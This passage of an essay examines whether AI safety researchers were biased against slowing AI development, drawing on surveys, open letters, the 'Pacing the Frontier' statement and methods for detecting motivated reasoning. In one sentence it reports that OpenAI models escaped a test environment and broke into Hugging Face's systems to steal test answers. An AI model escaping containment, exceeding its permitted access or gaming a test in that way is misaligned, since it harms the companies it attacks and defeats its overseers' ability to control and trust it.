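On pausing or slowing AI, however, AE Studio reported only respondents' own views, not their predictions of what others thought. The survey therefore doesn't show pluralistic ignorance about slowing down.

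In the last of those mistakes, researchers overestimated their colleagues' caution about capabilities research. If they silently favoured restraint in a field they believed to be hostile to it, one might expect them to underestimate that caution instead. But two respondents found the questions about capabilities unclear, and being careful in one's own research is different from asking companies to slow down.

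### Seventeen interviews

*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), published by the research group FAR AI, reports on interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Three advocated slowing AI in some way, and one was explicitly against it. When McLean asked about the field's mistakes, three people said that campaigning for a pause was a bad idea, and one supported a pause.

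This looks like less support than AE Studio found, but McLean did not ask everyone about slowing AI, so these numbers include only people who raised the subject. Nobody was available from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where support for restraint is strong.

Two people who objected to a pause show why a single percentage can mislead. The alignment researcher Alex Turner would have preferred slower AI development, but he regarded proposals for a pause as a panicked response to baseless theories about how AI could become dangerous. Nora Belrose, who put the chance of an AI takeover at around 1%, thought a pause would force safety researchers to test their ideas on weak models and would drive capabilities research underground. Neither is a good example of the people Grace described, who expected a catastrophe and still dismissed restraint.

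Some participants agreed with Grace that the field had neglected other routes to safety, and three said it had long underestimated public outreach and regulation. One of the three, Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's American organisation, accused AI safety people of motivated reasoning. She thought they unconsciously wanted the solution to be technical because they found technical work fun. Another, Jamie Bernardi, blamed a general mistrust of governments and too little faith that people could solve coordination problems.

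If Bernardi is right, researchers may have neglected policy because of their existing beliefs about governments rather than their personal preferences. Elmore's explanation would also be convenient for someone who campaigns for a pause, though that doesn't make it wrong. Four participants offered a third possibility, that too many people in the field adopt the views of a few prominent thinkers. If so, a few early sceptics of regulation could have influenced many researchers who had no strong feelings about it.

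Before a summit in February 2026, 59 AI safety leaders answered a survey that let them choose up to three of 14 areas that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy and policy came near the top, and only 15% chose technical safety research. That figure is weak evidence of how important they considered technical research, because someone who valued it but thought it already had enough money would not have chosen it. Slowing down AI was not among the 14 areas, and one respondent wrote that it should have been its own category.

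### The letters of 2023 and 2025

Signing a public letter is usually riskier than answering a survey. In March 2023 the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed it, as did Elon Musk. None of the leading companies agreed to pause.

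Anyone at OpenAI or Google who signed was publicly asking their employer to stop some of its most important work. Geoffrey Hinton, who was still at Google, did not sign. After he resigned, he told the New York Times that he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had left. But he told CNN that he had not signed because people in China would not stop if people in America did, so his job may not have been the deciding reason. Outsiders risked little by signing. Musk signed, and announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later.

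The people who did not sign also had different reasons. Yudkowsky refused because he thought the letter asked for too little, so counting every missing signature as opposition to slowing AI would misclassify him.

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement did not ask them to stop any of their work.

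The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Hinton and Bengio signed, along with people from well outside the field, such as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign. For their employees, signing would have meant opposing what several of the companies openly hoped to build.

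### Did effective altruists hide their fears?

In April 2026 Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI but was speaking for himself, suggested that some effective altruists had not been fully open about their fears. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and its members have funded and staffed much of AI safety.

Bensinger complained on X that some people, especially Amodei and those close to Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), tended to be strategic about how they presented their views instead of just reporting them. He said they assumed that alignment was under control unless someone proved otherwise, and that governments could not coordinate unless someone proved that they could. Grace made a similar complaint about different standards, but Bensinger also said that people had deliberately played down the danger to avoid looking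 alarmist.

Scott Alexander replied that this was untrue. He cited Holden Karnofsky, a former head of Open Philanthropy who now works at Anthropic. Karnofsky had put the chance of catastrophe at 50% on his blog, and had said that if everyone thought as he did, "we would probably just pause AI development". Alexander also quoted Amodei, who had given a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Amodei had said he wished there were five to ten more years before human-level AI, but that foreign competition made an agreement to slow down very hard to enforce. Alexander accused MIRI and some pause campaigners of trying to sabotage every strategy except their own.

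Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety group Redwood Research, thought Bensinger and Alexander were both wrong about who believed what. He said Bensinger had caricatured the people who used to work on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, and that they had never pressed him to play down his concerns. But he thought it was somewhat reasonable to accuse Anthropic of the double standard about alignment and coordination. He also disagreed with Alexander, saying that some effective altruists did equivocate about their beliefs.

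Shlegeris also thought Amodei was being fairly honest. He believed Amodei sincerely put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 5%. The 25% presumably included other disasters, such as a permanent dictatorship. Shlegeris considered Amodei's low estimate a serious mistake, but it would explain why Amodei sounded calm without hiding anything.

Bensinger apologised to Shlegeris for sloppy wording and for seeming to condemn everyone at Open Philanthropy. In a longer reply to Alexander, he kept his main complaint about Anthropic. He argued that anyone can find a frightening quotation, and that people should look at the company's average statement, weighted by how visible the company tries to make it. Amodei had given his 25% estimate when asked in an onstage interview, and Anthropic had put no urgent warning on the front page of its website. Alexander withdrew his claim that MIRI had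 a strategy of undermining effective altruists.

Bensinger's test is good, but neither he nor the others had sampled a company's statements and rated them. They relied on quotations they remembered and people they knew.

Even if Bensinger is right, hiding a fear is different from motivated reasoning, because a person who conceals her estimate of the risk may have weighed the evidence well. But her colleagues would hear only her reassuring statements and could conclude that few people shared their worries. If a few prominent people hid their fears out of caution, they could create this kind of pluralistic ignorance among everyone else.

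### *Pacing the Frontier*

Three months later, on 28 July, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies publicly asked for help in preparing to slow down (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had 1,324 signatures when the blogger Simon Willison described it a few days later.

The signatories warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then move faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that progress, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

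*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Many signatories work on capabilities, so the statement doesn't measure the views of safety researchers alone. The signatories also called for much less than the policy in AE Studio's question. Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that he had talked to many of them and that "they don't want a pause".

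Some people signed despite doubting that pacing AI would work. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes comments that signatories left beside their names. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, hoped the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. If employees had been underestimating their colleagues' concern, a public list of names would help correct that.

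Employees risked much less by signing than they would have in 2023, and OpenAI researchers who signed were agreeing with their employer. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported the idea, while Meta declined to comment. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

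The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, praised the organisers for asking for about as much as they could without losing signatures. The same post treats the number of signatures as strong evidence that support for avoiding catastrophe was greater than people had thought. But a cheaper signature and a milder request would produce more names even if nobody's views had changed. Here is an invented company with 100 researchers:

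| View of slowing AI | Researchers | Sign if the company objects | Sign if the company approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly in favour | 20 | 10 | 18 |
| Mildly in favour | 50 | 2 | 25 |
| Opposed | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 12 | 46 |

Nearly four times as many people sign when the company approves as when it objects, but each signature is weaker evidence of strong support. Ten of the twelve people who sign when the company objects are strongly in favour, compared with fewer than half of those who sign when it approves.

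An employee's willingness to take a real risk would be stronger evidence of their views than a statement of belief. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a conditional pledge, in which researchers would promise to make a personal sacrifice to slow capabilities research if certain conditions were met. Making the promise would itself be such evidence, even before it took effect. Coxon made this kind of sacrifice when he resigned from Anthropic that September, before his shares in the company vested.

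Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that went further than the July statement. He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for its rivals, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. That step requires some sacrifice, since the evaluators may find things a company would prefer to keep private. The other two proposals would require a much larger sacrifice from Anthropic, but only if other companies and governments joined in.

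### Did a bias lift?

If Grace's charge is right, researchers may have gradually overcome a bias against an unwelcome idea during these years. But they would have behaved in much the same way if they had responded sensibly to new evidence and found that speaking up had become safer.

New evidence had certainly come out before *Pacing the Frontier* appeared. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. Nolan reports that Anthropic had also warned in June that its models were writing most of its code. Suppose a researcher had thought there was a 30% chance that the world would need to slow AI within a few years, and that a break-in like this was three times as likely if a slowdown would be needed than if it wouldn't. She should raise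 her estimate to 56%, because 0.3 × 3 / (0.3 × 3 + 0.7) = 0.56. She would go from doubting that a slowdown would be needed to thinking it probably would, even if she had never been biased.

Other signatories may not have changed their minds, since someone who always believed the race argument could still support international tools for slowing everyone at once. The signatories cite competitive pressure on companies and countries as a reason such tools are necessary.

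For people who already wanted to slow AI, the new evidence probably mattered less than the fact that saying so had become easier. Most of AE Studio's respondents favoured slowing AI in 2024, two years before the break-in and with no encouragement from the large companies. But those respondents and the 2026 signatories are mostly different people, and nobody has tracked the same researchers over time.

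The best argument that researchers were biased earlier is that they could have asked for much of this sooner. Grace suggested in 2022 that AI companies agree in advance on what would lead them to pause, and people could have understood why that might be useful before any break-in. A researcher who dismissed her suggestion then but signed *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026 needs to explain the change. The researcher might answer that few people in government would have listened in 2022. That is plausible, but the companies could still have talked to one another.

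A change of mind after dramatic news also doesn't show that someone had been reasoning well before it. In the experiments that Kunda reviewed, people who strongly wanted to believe something still gave it up when they could not refute the evidence against it, so a biased researcher might also have signed after the break-in at Hugging Face. New evidence and having less to lose by signing are enough to explain why so many people signed in 2026, but they don't explain why Grace's friends had said "of course not" so quickly in private, where they had very little to lose by saying yes.

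## How could such a bias be detected?

A wish could explain why Grace's friends said "of course not" so quickly, and she lists several candidates. But anyone who looks for a motive behind an opinion about AI will nearly always find one, whatever the opinion is. A good test is whether people do something that a biased person would do and an unbiased person probably wouldn't.

### Motives on both sides

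People who warn of catastrophe have motives too. Some work at organisations whose donors fear AI, and might lose their jobs if they said the danger was small. Their friends often share their view, and after years of predicting disaster in public they may want events to prove them right. Many of them also love technology and would be delighted to conclude that AI is safe to build. An observer who already knows what such a person thinks can pick whichever motive fits that view.

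If an observer can find a plausible motive for 95% of biased researchers and 95% of unbiased ones, finding a motive doesn't change the odds that a researcher is biased. The motive would be informative only if the observer could use it to predict something else, such as that the researcher's opinion will change when her interests do.

Someone accused of bias can also easily accuse the accuser of it. In *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* (2016), an essay about choosing good causes, Gregory Lewis imagines Oliver, who loves opera and claims that giving money to it is the best way to improve human welfare. Eleanor suspects him of bias, but he can answer that she is biased against opera because her idea of the good is too narrow. Lewis adds that people judge who is biased partly by their own opinions on the question, so if Eleanor ignores everyone she considers biased, she may only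 reinforce what she already believes.

### What a motive does to testimony

An expert's endorsement is weaker evidence when the expert has a motive to give it. Suppose an expert with no stake endorses 90% of good plans and 30% of bad ones. Her endorsement multiplies the odds that a plan is good by 0.9/0.3 = 3. A second expert also endorses 90% of good plans, but he enjoys this kind of work so much that he endorses 80% of the bad ones too. His endorsement multiplies the odds by only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1.

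A listener who began with a 50% chance that the plan was good should move to 75% after hearing the first expert and to 53% after hearing the second. The second expert's motive makes his endorsement weak evidence for the plan, but it doesn't show that the plan is bad. Nine or ten endorsements like his would match one from the first expert, but only if those experts had judged the plan independently.

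A statement that goes against the speaker's interest does not always deserve the extra weight people often give it. If the first expert refuses to endorse a plan, the odds that it is good fall to a seventh of what they were. If the second refuses, they fall only by half, because he rejects 10% of good plans and 20% of bad ones. If his enthusiasm also made him endorse 99% of good plans instead of 90%, his refusal would be strong evidence and would divide the odds by twenty.

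These figures apply only to an expert's word alone. When an interpretability researcher says that slowing AI is hopeless and explains why, her listeners can check the explanation. She could be, as Lewis puts it, "biased and right", but they should still discount her explanation a little. Lewis gives the example of a friendly Christian apologist who sets out reasons for believing in God. Each reason may be fair, but she has probably chosen them to favour her side, so a listener who hears nobody else will get a poor idea of the overall balance of reasons.

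### The same questions for both plans

A researcher can examine her own reasoning by asking the same questions about technical safety research and about slowing AI: whether anything similar has worked before, who would have to cooperate, how useful a partial success would be, and what harm a failure would do.

The question about cooperation often reveals a double standard. People reject a slowdown because careless developers would ignore it. But an alignment technique doesn't protect against developers who don't use it, and careless developers have a reason to leave it out if it makes a system slower or more expensive. A researcher who counts careless developers as an objection to one plan should count them as an objection to the other. She may still find that her technique adds little enough delay and expense for everyone to adopt it, which would be a good reason to prefer it.

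She could also record how long she spends on each argument, since Edwards and Smith found that people tend to spend longer on arguments that contradict their beliefs. If her notes contain twelve objections to a treaty and two to her own research programme, the plans may really differ, or she may have stopped looking for problems with her own. She could spend an afternoon trying to write ten more objections to her research to help her find out.

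### The reversal test

Someone who opposes slowing AI can ask whether she would like it to go faster. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) proposed this kind of question as a check for status quo bias, an unjustified preference for things as they are. They were writing about genetic engineering that might safely raise human intelligence. Some people think the results would be bad for society, but presumably nearly all of them would also oppose lowering intelligence. People who oppose both changes seem to believe that the present level is about the best possible, and Bostrom and Ord argued that they should explain why.

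The argument relies on such a coincidence being unlikely. If the best pace of AI progress is equally likely to be anywhere between half and twice the present pace, the chance that it lies within 5% of the present pace is only about 7%.

Many of Grace's colleagues wanted to avoid speeding AI up but would not consider slowing it down, which is the pattern the test looks for. They could answer that a slower pace would be better, but that the drawbacks of bringing it about would outweigh the benefit. Bostrom and Ord accept this kind of answer, noting that the United States might reasonably keep its old units of measurement, even though the metric system is better, because switching would be so expensive. A researcher could also say that a slowdown might help a little or go very badly wrong, for example by handing the lead to a careless company. Bostrom and Ord accept that too, provided she has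 also considered how a slowdown might turn out better than expected.

They designed a second version of the test for people who object that change is disruptive. In it, a chemical gets into the water supply and slightly damages everyone's brain, so people take a treatment that permanently raises intelligence by the same amount. Years later the chemical disappears. If nobody does anything, people will become more intelligent than they originally were. Hardly anyone would poison the water to prevent this, so very few people can really think higher intelligence is bad.

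In the AI version of this story, a flood of cheap chips is about to speed up AI progress, and governments introduce a rule that slows it by the same amount. A few years later the chips become scarce again, but the rule remains, and progress falls below its original pace. A researcher who would leave the rule in place objects only to the trouble of slowing AI, not to the slower pace itself, and can turn to how much trouble that would be. A researcher who would campaign to repeal the rule thinks a slower pace is worse, perhaps because she expects overhangs or wants cures for disease sooner.

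Bostrom and Ord note that the reversal test is less decisive for very large changes, because the best value is more likely to lie within a wide range than a narrow one. The test is therefore a stronger challenge to someone who rejects a 10% slowdown than to someone who rejects a fifty-year ban. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord believed, and that they overlooked a way to meet its burden of proof.

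A researcher could fail the test without protecting her salary or her friendships, because people seem to favour the status quo even when they have little stake in it. In one experiment that Bostrom and Ord describe, participants imagined inheriting money and chose among four investments. An investment became much more popular when the experimenters said that much of the money was already in it.

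### When the best plan is also the most enjoyable

Lewis finds Oliver's claim about the opera suspicious because the best thing for one purpose is seldom the best for another, even a related one. Fast runners also tend to throw far, but it would be astonishing if the world's best sprinter were also its best discus thrower. Top athletes train for one event at the expense of others, and someone among the many people who run nearly as fast as the champion will probably throw farther. A researcher makes a claim similar to Oliver's when she concludes that the work she most enjoys is also the work that most reduces the risk from AI.

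Her claim is probably less surprising than his, though. Lewis says such coincidences are more likely when there are few options or when the two qualities are closely related, and people are often best at the work they enjoy. Suppose she is choosing among eight kinds of work, and a biased researcher would call their favourite the most useful 90% of the time. If enjoyment had nothing to do with usefulness, an unbiased researcher would say the same one time in eight, so the coincidence would multiply the odds of bias by about seven. If people's skills follow their tastes so closely that their favourite work is also their most useful half the time, it would multiply the odds by only 1.8.

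A better sign of bias, according to Lewis, is that someone changes her mind about an important question but not about anything that depends on it. He observes that people who take up effective altruism after choosing a career often keep the career and find new reasons why it is best for them. He admits he has made similar arguments for global poverty charities, and doubts that his own decision to stay in medicine was based on its merits.

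One possible sign of this bias is that a researcher's stated reason for her work changes but her experiments don't. Suppose she studied image classifiers because they interested her, then became convinced that AI might kill everyone, and now says that the same research is her best way to prevent it. The experiments that reveal most about dangerous systems are unlikely to be exactly the ones she had already planned, so her plans should have changed. If they haven't, she has probably changed only how she describes them. It would be easier to defend the weaker claim that her research is useful and that she is good at it.

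The same suspicion applies to safety researchers in general. One reader of the LessWrong version of *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* pointed out that Yudkowsky had started that site partly to persuade people that funding safe AI was the best use of their money, and that much of the reasoning there reached this conclusion wherever it started. Another reader agreed, but added that a conclusion can be suspicious without being wrong.

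### Considering the opposite

Imagining that one is wrong seems to reduce bias more than trying to be fair. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested this in two experiments, one on how people take in new evidence about social issues and the other on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. They told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible. They led others to consider the opposite of what they believed, either by telling them to or by giving them materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. Considering the opposite reduced bias more in both experiments.

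A researcher who has just read about a failed arms treaty could ask herself whether she would have thought it equally relevant to AI if it had succeeded. She could also imagine that by 2040 her own research has turned out to be useless and an agreement to slow AI has worked, and write down how this happened. Since the materials helped as well as the instructions, she might read a good history of a technology that societies restrained before she makes up her mind.

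It would be hard to know whether the exercise had worked. Zenker (2018), writing about legal decisions, counts a debiasing technique as successful only if people decide differently and the new decision also meets an independent standard, such as the law. No such standard exists for whether AI development should slow down. A researcher who considers the opposite and changes her mind may have corrected a bias or talked herself out of a sound opinion.

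All four tests also depend on the judgement of the person who may be biased. In 2002 the psychologists Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross coined the term "bias blind spot" for people's tendency to see biases in others more readily than in themselves. Good intentions don't seem to remove it. According to The Jury Expert, a publication about trials, mock jurors who promised to be impartial and disregard news reports about a case still showed bias in their decisions.

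Passing her own test should therefore reassure a researcher only mildly. Suppose a biased person fails such a test 60% of the time, and an unbiased person fails it 30% of the time because she is unusually hard on herself. If a researcher put the chance that she was biased at 50% before passing, she should put it at about 36% afterward. She would learn more by showing her notes to a colleague who prefers the other plan.

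### Following people through a job change

Outsiders can look for bias across a whole field without having to determine any individual's motives. If working for an AI company affects what people believe, their views should change after they join. Researchers who study the field could survey job applicants about their views before the companies decide whom to hire, and again a year later.

Applicants who were turned down provide a comparison. Suppose 60% of both hired and rejected applicants support slowing AI at the start. A year later, support has fallen to 55% among those rejected and 45% among those hired. News about AI would have reached both groups, so the extra ten-point drop among those hired is an estimate of the job's effect. The comparison is fairest between applicants who only just got the job and those who only just missed it, because companies may pick applicants whose opinions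 were already moving toward the company's.

Even a clear result could reflect either bias or knowledge that people gain inside a company. Lewis discusses how to tell insider knowledge from what he calls "insider beliefs". One way is to see whether insiders make better predictions on related questions. For example, insiders and outsiders could both forecast what AI models will be able to do in six months. If the insiders do better, they probably know something the outsiders don't, although knowing a lot about models wouldn't make them good judges of diplomacy.

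This suggests asking separately about subjects where insiders have an advantage and subjects where they don't. An engineer at an AI company may well learn that a safety method works better than outsiders suppose. She learns very little from her job about whether China would keep to an agreement. If she becomes more confident about the method and stays as hopeful as before about an agreement, she may have learned something. If she also becomes less hopeful about an agreement, that is more suspicious.

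Lewis also suggests looking at the order in which people meet two ideas. Some AI safety researchers studied machine learning before policy, and others did the reverse. If those who began with machine learning favour technical work much more often than those who began with policy, even after both groups have seen the same arguments, their first subject has probably influenced some people's judgement. But the result wouldn't show which group was biased, and the comparison would need to account for people who chose their first subject because of views they already held.

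### How many people a study needs

AI safety is a small field, and this limits what anyone can find out about it. Suppose 60% of one group of researchers support slowing AI and 50% of another group do. A study that surveys n people from each group has an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, if

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

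Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' levels of support and p is their average. With 60% and 50%, n is about 390.

| Support in the two groups | People needed in each |
|---|---|
| 55% and 50% | about 1,560 |
| 60% and 50% | about 390 |
| 70% and 50% | about 90 |
| 80% and 50% | about 40 |

Two groups of 390 would total 780 people, about 70% of the 1,100 thought to be working on AI safety in 2025. AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. A survey of that size can detect a gap of about 25 percentage points between two equal halves, but a salary or a friendship may have a much smaller effect that still matters.

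A study that follows the same people over time needs fewer participants. Suppose that after joining a company, 15% of people stop supporting a slowdown and 5% start supporting one, so support falls by ten percentage points. A study could detect this by interviewing about 155 people twice. Including the unsuccessful applicants would require more participants, but the study would still be feasible if several companies took part.

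### Swapping who benefits

Another design uses vignettes, which are short invented stories. Experimenters give everyone the same story except for one detail, which they vary at random, so any difference in the answers should come from that detail.

A vignette for AI safety might describe to technical researchers an international agreement to slow AI for three years, paid for by a new fund. Half of them read that the fund will also spend a billion dollars on technical safety research. The other half read that it will spend the same amount on policy institutes. Everyone then estimates how likely the countries are to keep to the agreement, which should depend little on who gets the grants. If the first group gives clearly higher estimates, their interest in the money has probably affected their judgement of the facts.

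If the experimenters asked whether the agreement was a good idea, a preference for the version that funds technical work would not necessarily show bias, because researchers could honestly think that technical work reduces the risk. A vignette that delayed either the participant's own company or a rival would have a similar flaw, since employees may sincerely believe that their company is more careful.

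Invented grants are also a much weaker temptation than real shares, and safety researchers might guess the experiment's purpose. If they showed no bias, they could still be biased about their own employers. But expertise doesn't seem to make people immune to changes of wording. Bostrom and Ord cite a study in which both doctors and patients changed their preferences between two lung cancer treatments depending on whether researchers described the likely results in terms of deaths or survival.

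### Ignorance that looks like motive

An engineer at an AI company who dismisses the danger may never have had it explained to him, even if his dismissal looks like motivated reasoning. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, about their opinions and their familiarity with certain AI safety ideas. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on.

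The experts who knew less about it were more likely to say that people overstate catastrophic risks, though the correlation was weak (0.23 in size, or about 5% of the variation in their answers). The gap was larger on whether people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly. Of the experts less familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than people, 41% agreed that they can, compared with 15% of those who knew the subject well.

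Financial interest doesn't explain the answers very well either. The industry professionals were the most inclined to say the risks were overstated, as one might expect of people whose companies profit from AI. But they were also the least inclined to say safety work wastes time, even less than the safety researchers. The survey included only about 18 people from industry and 10 safety researchers, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

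Ignorance may not be the cause of low concern. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and about 90% of the people Field emailed did not reply. A better test would teach people something and see whether they change their minds. Field randomly gave each participant one of four short readings, three warning about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI, and found no significant differences in their effects. He thought this was consistent with people having firm and separate worldviews. But only 87 people got past the readings, about 22 per reading. A simple comparison of two groups that small would reliably detect only gaps of nearly 40 points or more, so the result is weak evidence of how firmly participants held their views.

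Someone could survey safety researchers in a similar way, asking how much they know about arms control, drug regulation or the history of restrained technologies. If those who know least are quickest to call a slowdown impossible, but reconsider after a good briefing, then they mostly lacked information. If they respond to the briefing with new objections, motivated reasoning becomes a more likely explanation. Some of the least informed may also have avoided the subject because they did not want to like what they found, and a survey of knowledge could not distinguish them from people who were merely uninformed.

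### Conditions written in advance

A researcher who writes down what would change her mind will find it harder to move the standard later. She might have written in 2022 that she would support slowing AI if a model escaped from a test environment and attacked another company. When a model did this to Hugging Face in July 2026, she would have had to support a slowdown or explain why she no longer accepted her own condition. Her explanation might be good, but she would at least notice that she needed one.

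Companies can do this too. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped the pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is the race argument again, which people in the field already knew long before Anthropic made the pledge.

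An unbiased company might have made the same change because its rivals caught up faster than it expected, or because it had hoped other companies would make the same promise and then saw that they would not. Suppose unbiased companies in this position would drop such a pledge 60% of the time, and biased ones 90% of the time. Seeing the change would then multiply the odds that the company is biased by only 1.5.

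Changing the pledge would be more suspicious if it had been about to force a pause, and less so if the company had said from the beginning that the pledge depended on what its rivals did. It would also help to know whether the company would have made the pledge stricter if its rivals had fallen behind. Without a written pledge, however, outsiders would have had nothing to compare the new policy with.

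### Opponents who work together

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and try to agree beforehand on what each result would mean. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried this with AI risk. According to *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), such work has taken months of structured discussion among small groups of experts, who still hardly converged. The experts disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what causes what, and much less about morality.

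Two researchers' failure to agree is poor evidence of bias. Unbiased people who start with very different beliefs may need a lot of evidence before they agree, and little of it may appear within a few months. A more useful test would be to compare how much each person changes her beliefs with how much she said she would.

Suppose a researcher who dislikes the idea of a slowdown puts the chance of a workable international agreement at 20%. She writes that she would raise it to 30% if countries agreed on joint testing of AI models, and lower it to 10% if their talks collapsed. Lowering it to 11% after a collapse would be close to what she said she would do, but raising it only to 22% after an agreement would fall well short. Anyone can be slow to change her mind, but if she is slow only when the news is unwelcome, her wishes are probably influencing her judgment. The talks can show how she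 responds to only one kind of news, so the organisers would need to ask her about many different events.

### Mapping the arguments

Koçak and colleagues developed a way to study disagreements without bringing anyone together. They had language models read transcripts of the Lex Fridman podcast from 2018 to 2026 and break each guest's argument about AI into a conclusion and its premises. The models labelled every premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value judgement. They also added premises the speaker seemed to assume but didn't state. Two people checked 200 of these argument chains, found nothing invented, and had no reservations about 196.

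The models then compared the arguments of optimists and pessimists to find where they disagreed. On extinction and similar risks, 40% of the basic disagreements were about causes, 26% about forecasts, 19% about current facts and 11% about values. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

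These results don't rule out motivated reasoning, because the evidence is least conclusive for forecasts and claims about causes, so people's wishes can most easily influence their judgment there. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why the speakers argue as they do, and they warn that what people say may differ from their private reasoning. Podcast guests are also an unusual group, and few of them were discussing whether to slow AI down.

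But an analyst could use the same method to look for double standards. She could collect what safety researchers have written about technical work and about slowing AI, and extract the premises from each. If a researcher argues that a treaty is hopeless because nothing like it has ever worked, the analyst can check whether he applies that premise to aligning superintelligence, which nobody has done before either.

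The method could also show whether people keep a conclusion while their reasons for it change, as Yudkowsky did when he went on planning to build AI quickly. Suppose a researcher opposed a slowdown in 2022 because the public would never support it, in 2024 because China would not agree, and in 2026 because it would create an overhang. She may have held all three views from the start and mentioned whichever seemed most relevant at the time. An analyst could look for the later reasons in her earlier writing and check whether her confidence fell when she gave up an earlier one.
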